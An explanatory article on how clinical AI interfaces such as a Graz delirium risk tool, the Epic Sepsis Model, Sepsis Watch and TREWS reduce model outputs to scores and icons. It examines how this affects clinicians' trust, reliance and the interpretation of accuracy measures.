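# Clinicians' trust in AI diagnostic tools and what the interface hides

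## What reaches the clinician's screen and what is left out

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that help doctors and nurses make decisions about individual patients. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote down. Newer ones use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in the records or images of thousands of past patients and uses them to estimate how likely a new patient is to have a disease. Hospitals use these AI tools to read X-rays, to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to identify which patients on a ward need attention first.

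A diagnostic model may take in dozens of laboratory values and drug codes, but the clinician sees only a score, a coloured icon, a marked region on an image or a sentence or two. *Interface abstraction* is the reduction of a model's inputs, computation and uncertainty to something short enough to read between two patients. Some of this reduction is unavoidable, but it leaves out much of what would help the clinician decide whether to act on the output. The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians distrust tools they cannot see into and whether showing them more would help. Clinicians have come to trust some opaque tools, and some explanations have made their judgement worse.

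### One patient, from record to icon

Mrs Huber, an invented patient, is 79 and arrives on a trauma ward in the Austrian city of Graz with a broken hip. The staff use a real AI tool to assess her risk of delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that is common in older patients after surgery and that good nursing can partly prevent. In *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues (2026) followed 2,002 patients on such a ward for a year and compared the tool's predictions with what happened.

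The software starts with the hospital record: age, sex, coded diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, procedures, ward transfers and the nurses' assessments. It has no information about anything that nobody entered. For example, being without a hearing aid can add to a patient's disorientation, but if Mrs Huber left hers at home and nobody recorded it, the model can't take it into account. Many models also fill gaps in the data with estimates, and the final score doesn't show which values were estimated and which were measured.

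A random forest then turns the record into a score. This kind of model builds many decision trees, each on a random part of the training data, and combines their answers into one number. If Mrs Huber gets 0.31, the number doesn't show how much the trees' answers varied, who the roughly 19,000 inpatients in the training data were, or what the model was trained to predict. The developers counted a training patient as delirious if the record held a diagnosis code for delirium. Yet on the Graz ward, only 8 of the 168 patients who became delirious during their stay had such a code; Franceschini and colleagues found the others in discharge letters, nursing notes and psychiatric consultations. If coding was as patchy in the training hospitals, many delirious patients were labelled as not delirious in the training data.

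A score of 0.31 also does not necessarily mean a 31% chance. The developers up-sampled, repeating the rare delirium cases so that the model was trained on more of them. This tends to push raw scores above true frequencies unless someone corrects for it. Even people who work closely with a model can misunderstand its output. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis for patients* (Staes, Beck and colleagues, 2023) reports that a University of Utah team designed a display of six-month survival for cancer patients, and that some members at first took the model's output for expected survival, when it was a value for sorting patients into risk classes.

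The system then applies an alert threshold, the score above which it shows a warning. The Graz tool has two, at the 85th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk. The developers chose them based partly on how common delirium was and partly on how much preventive care the hospital could provide, so whether Mrs Huber's score triggers a warning depends partly on staffing. With these thresholds, 15% of patients should trigger a warning, but 32% did on the trauma ward, presumably because its patients are older and frailer than those the developers used to set the thresholds. Hospitals can also set different thresholds for the same score, as American hospitals do with a widely sold sepsis model.

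In the last step, the ward list replaces the score with a red icon for patients above the upper threshold, a yellow icon for those between the two thresholds, and an empty cell for everyone else. If Mrs Huber is at the 88th percentile, for example, she gets a yellow icon. Readers can use the published counts to work out what each display meant on this ward.

| On the ward list | Patients | Developed delirium | Share |
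|---|---|---|---|
| Red icon ("very high risk") | 296 | 106 | 36% |
| Yellow icon ("high risk") | 342 | 59 | 17% |
| No icon ("low risk") | 1,364 | 24 | 2% |

"High risk" therefore meant about one chance in six, and a nurse might well guess a higher figure. The colour also hides how close a patient is to a cutoff. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* describes a plan for a similar traffic light for children with pneumonia, with cutoffs at 20% and 40%. A child at 21% and a child at 39% would both be yellow, while a child at 41% would be red, with a respiratory consultation due within two hours.

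Clinicians in Graz can see some of the missing information by clicking on the icon or the empty cell. This opens a page with the patient's diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Franceschini and colleagues describe that page without mentioning any figure for how often each colour is right.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, whatever the tool's miss rate. They argue that this habit is harder to counter than the acceptance of a wrong alert, because there is no recommendation to question and the record later shows only that a clinician missed something. Nobody has yet tested the idea. In Graz, where the absence of an alert appeared as an empty cell, such reassurance would have been right 98% of the time but wrong for 24 people, and a nurse could not tell from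 the cell whether a patient was one of them.

### Four measures of accuracy

Researchers describe a tool's errors with a few standard measures, illustrated here with the Graz counts. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags (165 of 189, or 87%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag (1,340 of 1,813, or 74%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (165 of 638, or 26%).

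The positive predictive value is the most useful of these to someone looking at an icon, but it transfers least well from one ward to another because it falls as the condition gets rarer. On a ward where 2 patients in 100 became delirious, rather than 9 in 100 as on the trauma ward, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 6%. The value also falls when nurses act on the icon and prevent the delirium, because those patients are counted as false alarms.

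The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing. Franceschini and colleagues report 0.884, which they mistakenly explain as an 88.4% probability of correctly categorising patients who develop delirium. That would be sensitivity, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Calculated from the three categories in the table, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is about 0.83, so the published 0.884 presumably rests on the underlying score. The difference is a rough measure of the ranking information lost when the ward list shows icons instead of that score.

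Clinicians notice that AUROC alone does not establish whether a model suits their purpose. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, one clinician objected that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity does not suit the question at hand.

### Complexity, secrecy and display

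*Opacity* means that a user cannot tell why a system gave an output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons why a model may be a black box: it is too complicated for any human to understand, or it is proprietary. People cannot understand a deep neural network that reads scans even if they have all its code, but they could easily follow a simple proprietary points score if the company published it.

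Display choices can separately keep information from clinicians, and a Dutch tool for urinary infections shows this almost in isolation. Herter, Khuc and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a Machine Learning–Based Decision Support System for Urinary Tract Infections*, describe software that estimates how likely each of up to eight antibiotics is to work for an individual patient. The developers chose decision trees because people can read them, and had medical experts inspect them. They left the trees and confidence intervals off the screen because 15 models with many inputs would have confused general practitioners. The doctor saw a bar chart, always in the same order, and could click on a treatment to see what sort of past patients the estimate came from. The models' average AUROC was about 0.6, not far above guessing, and nothing in the published account of the display suggests that the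 bars showed this.

In the 36 practices that used the software, the share of treatments that succeeded rose from 75% to 80%, while in 29 comparison practices it stayed at 76%. This does not show that leaving information off the screen was harmless, because the researchers did not assign practices at random or compare two versions of the screen, and they could confirm that doctors had used the software for only 734 of 2,423 patients. But it is some evidence against the idea that a tool must show its workings to be of any use.

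Of these sources of opacity only the display is the interface designer's to change. A designer cannot make a neural network simple or oblige a company to publish its model, but can put an error rate or a range of uncertainty next to the output of either. Designers can also add an *explanation*, meaning anything beyond the prediction that is there to say why the model made it. With complex models this has a catch. As Rudin points out, such an explanation is usually a second model built to imitate most of the black box's behaviour, so it can be wrong about the very thing it explains. (Whether heat maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced a prediction, expose a faulty model is doubtful for related reasons.)

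Clinicians disagree about what they want added. The Utah team began by showing the 14 inputs that mattered most to its model and ended by showing all 45. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor asked for confidence intervals, "not just a score", while other participants wanted clear graphics and as little text as possible. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study of chest X-ray tools, partly explains the disagreement. Its interviewees wanted information that suited the task in front of them, regardless of the amount. Interviews show what clinicians would like to see, but testing whether it helps them catch a wrong output requires experiments with precisely defined terms.

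### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what a clinician does with a tool's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and clinicians' confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A doctor may trust a tool but be too busy to open it, or may doubt it but follow its advice because hospital policy requires it.

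People's stated trust in an AI can be only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants filled in a trust questionnaire and also made decisions with AI advice. Their answers correlated with their tendency to follow the advice at 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The figure may be different for clinicians, who know their field and are responsible for the result.

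*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives one common definition of *appropriate reliance* as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but warns that the literature has not settled on a definition. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Lee and See give an example of each from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, and operators in paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

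The word "calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Model calibration* is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all patients given a 30% probability, about 30 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. *Trust calibration* is the match between a clinician's trust and how often the tool is right. Either can exist without the other. A doctor who knows that a certain score runs too high and discounts it has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Good model calibration alone also doesn't make a model useful. A program that gave every patient on the Graz ward a 9.4% risk would match the overall frequency exactly but would be useless for deciding whom to watch.

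Trust can also be calibrated overall or case by case. Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right four times in five has calibrated trust overall. To be calibrated case by case, they must also trust it more when it is right. The display matters most for case-by-case calibration, because a yellow icon looked the same on the 59 patients who became delirious as on the 283 who did not. With nothing else on the screen, a nurse could tell the two groups apart only by what she knew about each patient.

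### Two clinicians with the same agreement rate

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans and is right on 80. Two clinicians see its answers and make the final decision.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agrees with the AI overall | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 100 |

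The two clinicians agree with the AI equally often but rely on it very differently. Clinician A accepts half of the AI's mistakes and rejects ten of its correct answers, ending up exactly as accurate as the AI alone, while Clinician B makes no mistakes. A trust questionnaire would not separate them either. Both could truthfully report trusting the tool about 80%, which matches its accuracy, so both would look perfectly calibrated. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point about the research literature: neither the share of decisions that agree with the AI nor the share that people switch after seeing its advice shows whether reliance was appropriate, and trust ratings may not show it either.

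The table still omits what clinician A would have decided alone. Suppose she wrote down a first answer before seeing the AI's, and never changed it when the AI agreed. On the 80 scans that the AI got right, her first answer was right on 60 and wrong on 20, and she switched to the AI's answer on 10 of those 20. On the 20 scans that the AI got wrong, she had already made the same mistake on 6. She had been right on the other 14, and she kept her answer on 10 and switched to the AI's on 4. So the AI misled her on only 4 of the 10 scans where they were both wrong, and seeing its answers raised her total of correct answers from 74 to 80.

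*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of this. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches when their first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, here in 10 of 20 cases. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong, here in 10 of 14 cases. Both require the experimenter to collect a first answer, but on a busy ward the alert often arrives before the clinician has formed one.

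Clinical research seldom measures any of this. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 measured trust explicitly, some by several methods: 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews and similar methods, 17 used behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only 6 used calibration metrics, which compare trust or reliance with whether the AI was correct. The review counts 11 of the 57 as reporting well-calibrated trust. This number can exceed the 6 studies with calibration metrics because the category includes studies that reported higher diagnostic accuracy or better performance. Three of the 11 also found signs of over-reliance or a related bias.

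By contrast, 28 of the 57 reported that trust, confidence or willingness to use the tool went up. Strong and colleagues caution against reading such increases as evidence of calibrated reliance, because more trust could lead clinician A to accept more of the AI's mistakes, even though it would do clinician B no harm. Objective measures of appropriate reliance are better, but of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis found that used them, 20 had lay participants.

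## The Epic sepsis score: one number with a different meaning in each hospital

American hospitals set their own thresholds for the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems offers as part of the electronic health record software it sells to hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

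The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, and updates it about every 15 minutes. What clinicians see besides the score depends on the hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two emergency departments in Houston, where a pop-up interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient who had scored 6 or more. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024), clinicians in Chicago described an alert screen that showed colour-coded patient data and let them order laboratory tests directly. They said the screen showed no trends over time, did not make clear why the alert had appeared, and could not be reopened once closed.

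The model has two versions. Version 1, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the training data. A person could follow this calculation if Epic published it, so version 1 is opaque mainly because Epic keeps it secret. Version 2, from 2022, is harder to follow even with full access. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and it draws on 66 features that Epic selected from 900 candidates.

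Version 1 is still widely used. In August 2025, Epic told researchers studying version 2 that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

### Version 1 and the clinicians' own suspicions

Epic's documentation gave version 1 of its sepsis model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis (67%). About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. An alert would be most useful to a doctor when staff were slow to treat a patient's sepsis, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely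 antibiotics.

Epic disputed the conclusions. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the company's objection that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. Lower thresholds do have that effect, but Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's missed. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified its training cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. However, one of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the difference to how each side defined the onset of sepsis.

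That difference matters for an early warning system. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Medicine Laboratories that Epic had defined onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat an infection could raise the score.

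Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They first used the highest score from each hospitalisation, then repeated the calculation with fewer and fewer of the scores. The strictest version excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since such an order suggests someone already suspects sepsis.

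| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order that suggests suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good in the top row and no better than guessing in the bottom row, even though both rows are from the same hospital. Clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, so the bottom row covers the period when a warning would have given them new information. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected that some of the model's input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion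 that the patient has sepsis".

The drop may also have occurred because hospitals have less data about a patient early in the stay, and any model does worse with less data. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data could account for much of the drop, and reliance on clinicians' orders for some of the rest. The interface makes that reliance more of a problem because it doesn't show that a doctor's own order may have raised the score. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees the score climb may therefore take it as a second opinion.

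The alerts came late in Houston as well. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, of which 7,183 produced an alert. In 550 of these, the patient developed sepsis within six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the stay raises the figure to 31%, but half of those alerts appeared after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

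Version 1 used the same weights everywhere, but its accuracy varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published validations and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, where staff would have particular use for a warning.

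### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic designed version 2 to answer much of this criticism. It trained the new model on Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition that combines signs of organ failure with a suspected infection. It also lets each hospital tune the model's weights using the records of its own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the systems on equal terms, the researchers calculated the threshold score each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

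| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would have to relearn what the score means, even if both hospitals set their alerts to catch 60% of cases. In Michigan she learned to take a score of 20 seriously because it is well above the threshold, but at Emory it is far below. If she learned only the new threshold, she would still misjudge the alerts, because about one in four flagged patients had sepsis at Emory, compared with about one in eight in Michigan. The screen would look the same to her at both hospitals, although her sense of the score was accurate only for Michigan's patients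 and Michigan's version of the model.

Some of the variation comes from the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated hospital stay. Emory and MetroHealth had more of the first kind, and most of their cases started in the emergency department. Tuning adds to the variation because it gives each health system different weights under the same product name. AUROC alone can also be misleading. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

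### Why a score of 60 is not a 60% risk

Epic once described the output of version 1 as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Even without that description, a reader could easily mistake a score from 0 to 100 for a percentage. Dutta and colleagues tested a tuned version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, and report that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, no more than 50% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

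The score can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, and AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every score would halve each patient's predicted risk, but the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. A model can therefore rank patients well even if its scores are poor estimates of their actual risk.

A probability also needs a time span, which the bare score lacks. Of the individual scores that reached the Michigan threshold of 14, about 2% were followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours, 3% within twelve hours, and 13% at some point later in the stay. All three are reasonable readings of the alert. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs the four-hour figure, while a team drawing up a watch list for the ward needs the figure for the whole stay.

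The score's meaning also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9, and 11.4% of the patients who reached it had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues report corresponding figures of 6.8% for the definition the government uses in hospital quality reporting and 5.9% for the one it uses to track sepsis nationally. Even with a single definition, the best threshold depended on the kind of patient. It was 18 instead of 9 for people admitted through the emergency department, and 36% of them would have reached 18.

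A hospital could partly address this by showing a local frequency next to the score, such as "about one in eight patients here who reach this score develop sepsis". It would first need to validate the model on its own patients, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend in any case. It would also have to choose a time span and a definition of sepsis, and recalculate the figure when its patients or the model changed.

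### The case for version 2 and for local tuning

Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure and at every threshold in all four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two by running version 1 in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%.

The new version also performed well on the test that the old one had failed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they used the first lactate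 order as the cutoff, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion, but 0.75 is well above version 1's 0.47.

Epic relies on this evidence in its response to the pooled results of Patel and colleagues. A spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the studies in the meta-analysis had mostly looked at first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tuning for differences between sites. The objection is fair for the sepsis model, since all the sepsis studies in the meta-analysis looked at version 1.

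It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from tuning, because version 2 also has a different type of model and a different training target, and Wong, Currey and colleagues had no untuned copy to compare. The closest available comparison is a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, from three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 as Epic supplies it. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient, in the middle of the range for the four tuned sites. Different hospitals have different patients, so this doesn't show that tuning is useless, but the published evidence doesn't show that tuning caused the improvement either. If tuning does help, fitting the model better to one hospital also makes its scores less meaningful to anyone reading them at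 another.

The results for the tuned sites may also somewhat overstate the score's accuracy. The alerts were live during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used in identifying sepsis. However, sepsis rates at the four sites stayed in line with earlier years. The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total, although patients who arrive with sepsis have less need of a prediction.

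### A thousand hospitalisations at Tufts

The Tufts model ran in silent mode, so clinicians did not see its scores. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospitalisations, and the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

In 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 33 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 20 of them and misses 13. It also wrongly flags 120 (12.4%) of the 967 who do not. Staff therefore get flags on 140 patients, one in seven of whom develops sepsis. Of the 860 patients without a flag, 13 (1.5%) develop it.

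Most of the false flags occur because sepsis is rare, with nearly 30 patients who don't have it for each one who does. The model would need a specificity of about 98%, with no loss of sensitivity, to cut the false flags to 20 and make half of all flags correct.

### One patient, many predictions

These figures count each hospitalisation once. Clinicians, however, see a score that changes throughout the day, and at each alert they have to judge whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the individual predictions, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

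For the per-patient calculation, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. For the per-prediction calculation, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, starting two hours after admission, then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

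A hypothetical patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and Wednesday, when nothing is wrong, and again on Friday, four hours before he develops sepsis. The per-patient method looks only at the eight hours before onset, so it counts one success and leaves out the two false alerts his nurses also received. Nobody on the ward could have applied that eight-hour window, because that requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin.

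Length of stay also makes the per-patient figure look better than it should. The median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. Someone who goes home after an afternoon in the emergency department has had little chance to set off a false alert, but the method still counts the absence of an alert as a correct negative.

Still, 0.62 may understate how well version 2 performs in general. Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions over eight hours and got 0.84, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve. Those hospitals had tuned the model and Tufts had not, which may explain part of the gap. Tufts probably used a stricter method too. It calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission, so the model got no credit for distinguishing the riskier early hours from the later ones. The published figures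 are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

The score creates a high workload. With version 1 in Michigan, according to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded the threshold would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis developing within four hours. With version 2, the range across the four health systems was 24 to 69 evaluations, although the definition of sepsis and the thresholds differed from those in the earlier study.

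### What happens when hospitals mute the alerts

Repeated false alerts lead to *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians pay less and less attention to warnings because most are irrelevant. A common remedy is to mute alerts for a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found in a simulation that an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, and they advise hospitals to use such strategies. They add that muting cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate.

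The Tufts results suggest that muting alerts can make them less accurate. With an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alerts earlier in their stay. Suppose a patient crosses the threshold at 6 a.m., the nurse examines her and finds nothing, and the system mutes the alerts until 2 p.m. Her score rises again at 10 a.m., and she develops sepsis at 3 p.m. The 6 a.m. alert counts as false because the sepsis came nine hours later, and the 10 a.m. alert, which would have been right, never appears.

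Muting changes which scores produce an alert but not the scores themselves. The 0.53 therefore measures the model together with a display rule, and a hospital that has validated only the model would not know about it. A nurse who comes on shift at 10 a.m. and relies on pop-ups cannot tell a muted alert from a low score. Karraz and Shahin's "AI Omission Trust", the habit of taking silence as reassurance, would do the most harm in this situation. The finding comes from one untuned model in one health system, and other hospitals could test it on stored scores without showing anything to clinicians.

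### Why clinicians dismiss the alerts

There is much less evidence on how clinicians respond to the score than on its accuracy. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago in 2023, when the hospital was using version 1. Six of the ten viewed the system positively, two were neutral and two were negative. So there was no general distrust of the system among them, even though its display was opaque and the model had performed badly elsewhere. Some of the less experienced clinicians found the interface visually appealing and easy to use, but neither quality shows whether an alert is right.

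The researchers report that more experienced clinicians were less favourable, but their own counts hardly support this. Four of the six people with up to two years of practice were positive, as were two of the four with more. Opinions differed more by how often people saw the alerts. All five who saw them once a day or less were positive, compared with one of the five who saw them several times a day. Perhaps the frequent users had learned how often the alerts were wrong. They may also have worked in places such as intensive care, where any interruption is unwelcome, and ten interviews are too few to separate the two explanations.

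The reasons clinicians gave for dismissing alerts are more informative, because redesigning the screen would not address some of them. Several dismissed an alert when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis. This fits the timing problems researchers found in Michigan and Houston, and a better explanation would not fix a late alert. This kind of distrust is justified, since 92% of the alerts in Houston were wrong about the next six hours.

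She would also have been wrong about 550 patients. To find them she would have had to judge the alerts one by one, but the clinicians in Chicago saw neither a clear reason for the alert nor any trend in the patient's data. One nurse said this made it difficult to discuss a patient with doctors, and they could not go back to the alert together because its screen would not reopen. When a clinician dismisses a correct alert for lack of this information, the interface has caused her to under-rely on the model. Showing the reasons might not have helped her find many of the 550, given how weak the model was, but there is more to gain with version 2, where up to a quarter of the flagged patients have sepsis.

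Some dismissals fit neither description. Clinicians in Chicago often overrode an alert that conflicted with their own assessment. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* reports a similarly lukewarm response to such alerts in interviews at another health system, which used a different warning tool. Interviews cannot establish whether the clinicians were right to override the alerts, because that depends on whether the clinician's assessment or the alert was correct.

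Studies of treatment and survival are also inconclusive. Kamran and colleagues cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after an alert based on the model came into use. But Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff looking for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

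## Sepsis Watch and TREWS: how clinicians came to trust two hospital alert systems

Duke University Hospital and Johns Hopkins each developed a sepsis alert with their own clinicians, and both development teams report that staff came to trust it. Duke's tool, Sepsis Watch, shows no reasons for its scores. The Johns Hopkins tool, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), shows brief reasons, but its busy users had little time to explore them. Both teams conclude that clinicians can trust a model without understanding how it works. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the trust was well placed.

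### Sepsis Watch: a phone call instead of a pop-up

Sepsis Watch replaced an earlier warning system at Duke that had failed. The old system's pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) is a case study of Sepsis Watch by the team that built and evaluated it.

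The new model uses a Gaussian process to estimate how a patient's vital signs and laboratory values changed between measurements, which staff took at irregular times. A recurrent neural network, a kind of deep learning model for sequences, then uses those estimates to score, every hour, the patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. Users could not reliably trace how such a network gets from its inputs to its output, experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause.

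Emergency physicians decided on treatment but did not see the screen. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitored all the emergency patients remotely on a tablet, which showed a coloured card for each patient. Black meant the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow meant high, medium and low risk. For every black or red card, the nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agreed that the patient needed sepsis treatment, the nurse tracked the required steps until staff completed them.

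A card turned red when the score passed 60%, but as with Epic's score, the percentage was not a probability. The positive predictive value at that threshold was only 20%, so about four in five red cards were false alarms.

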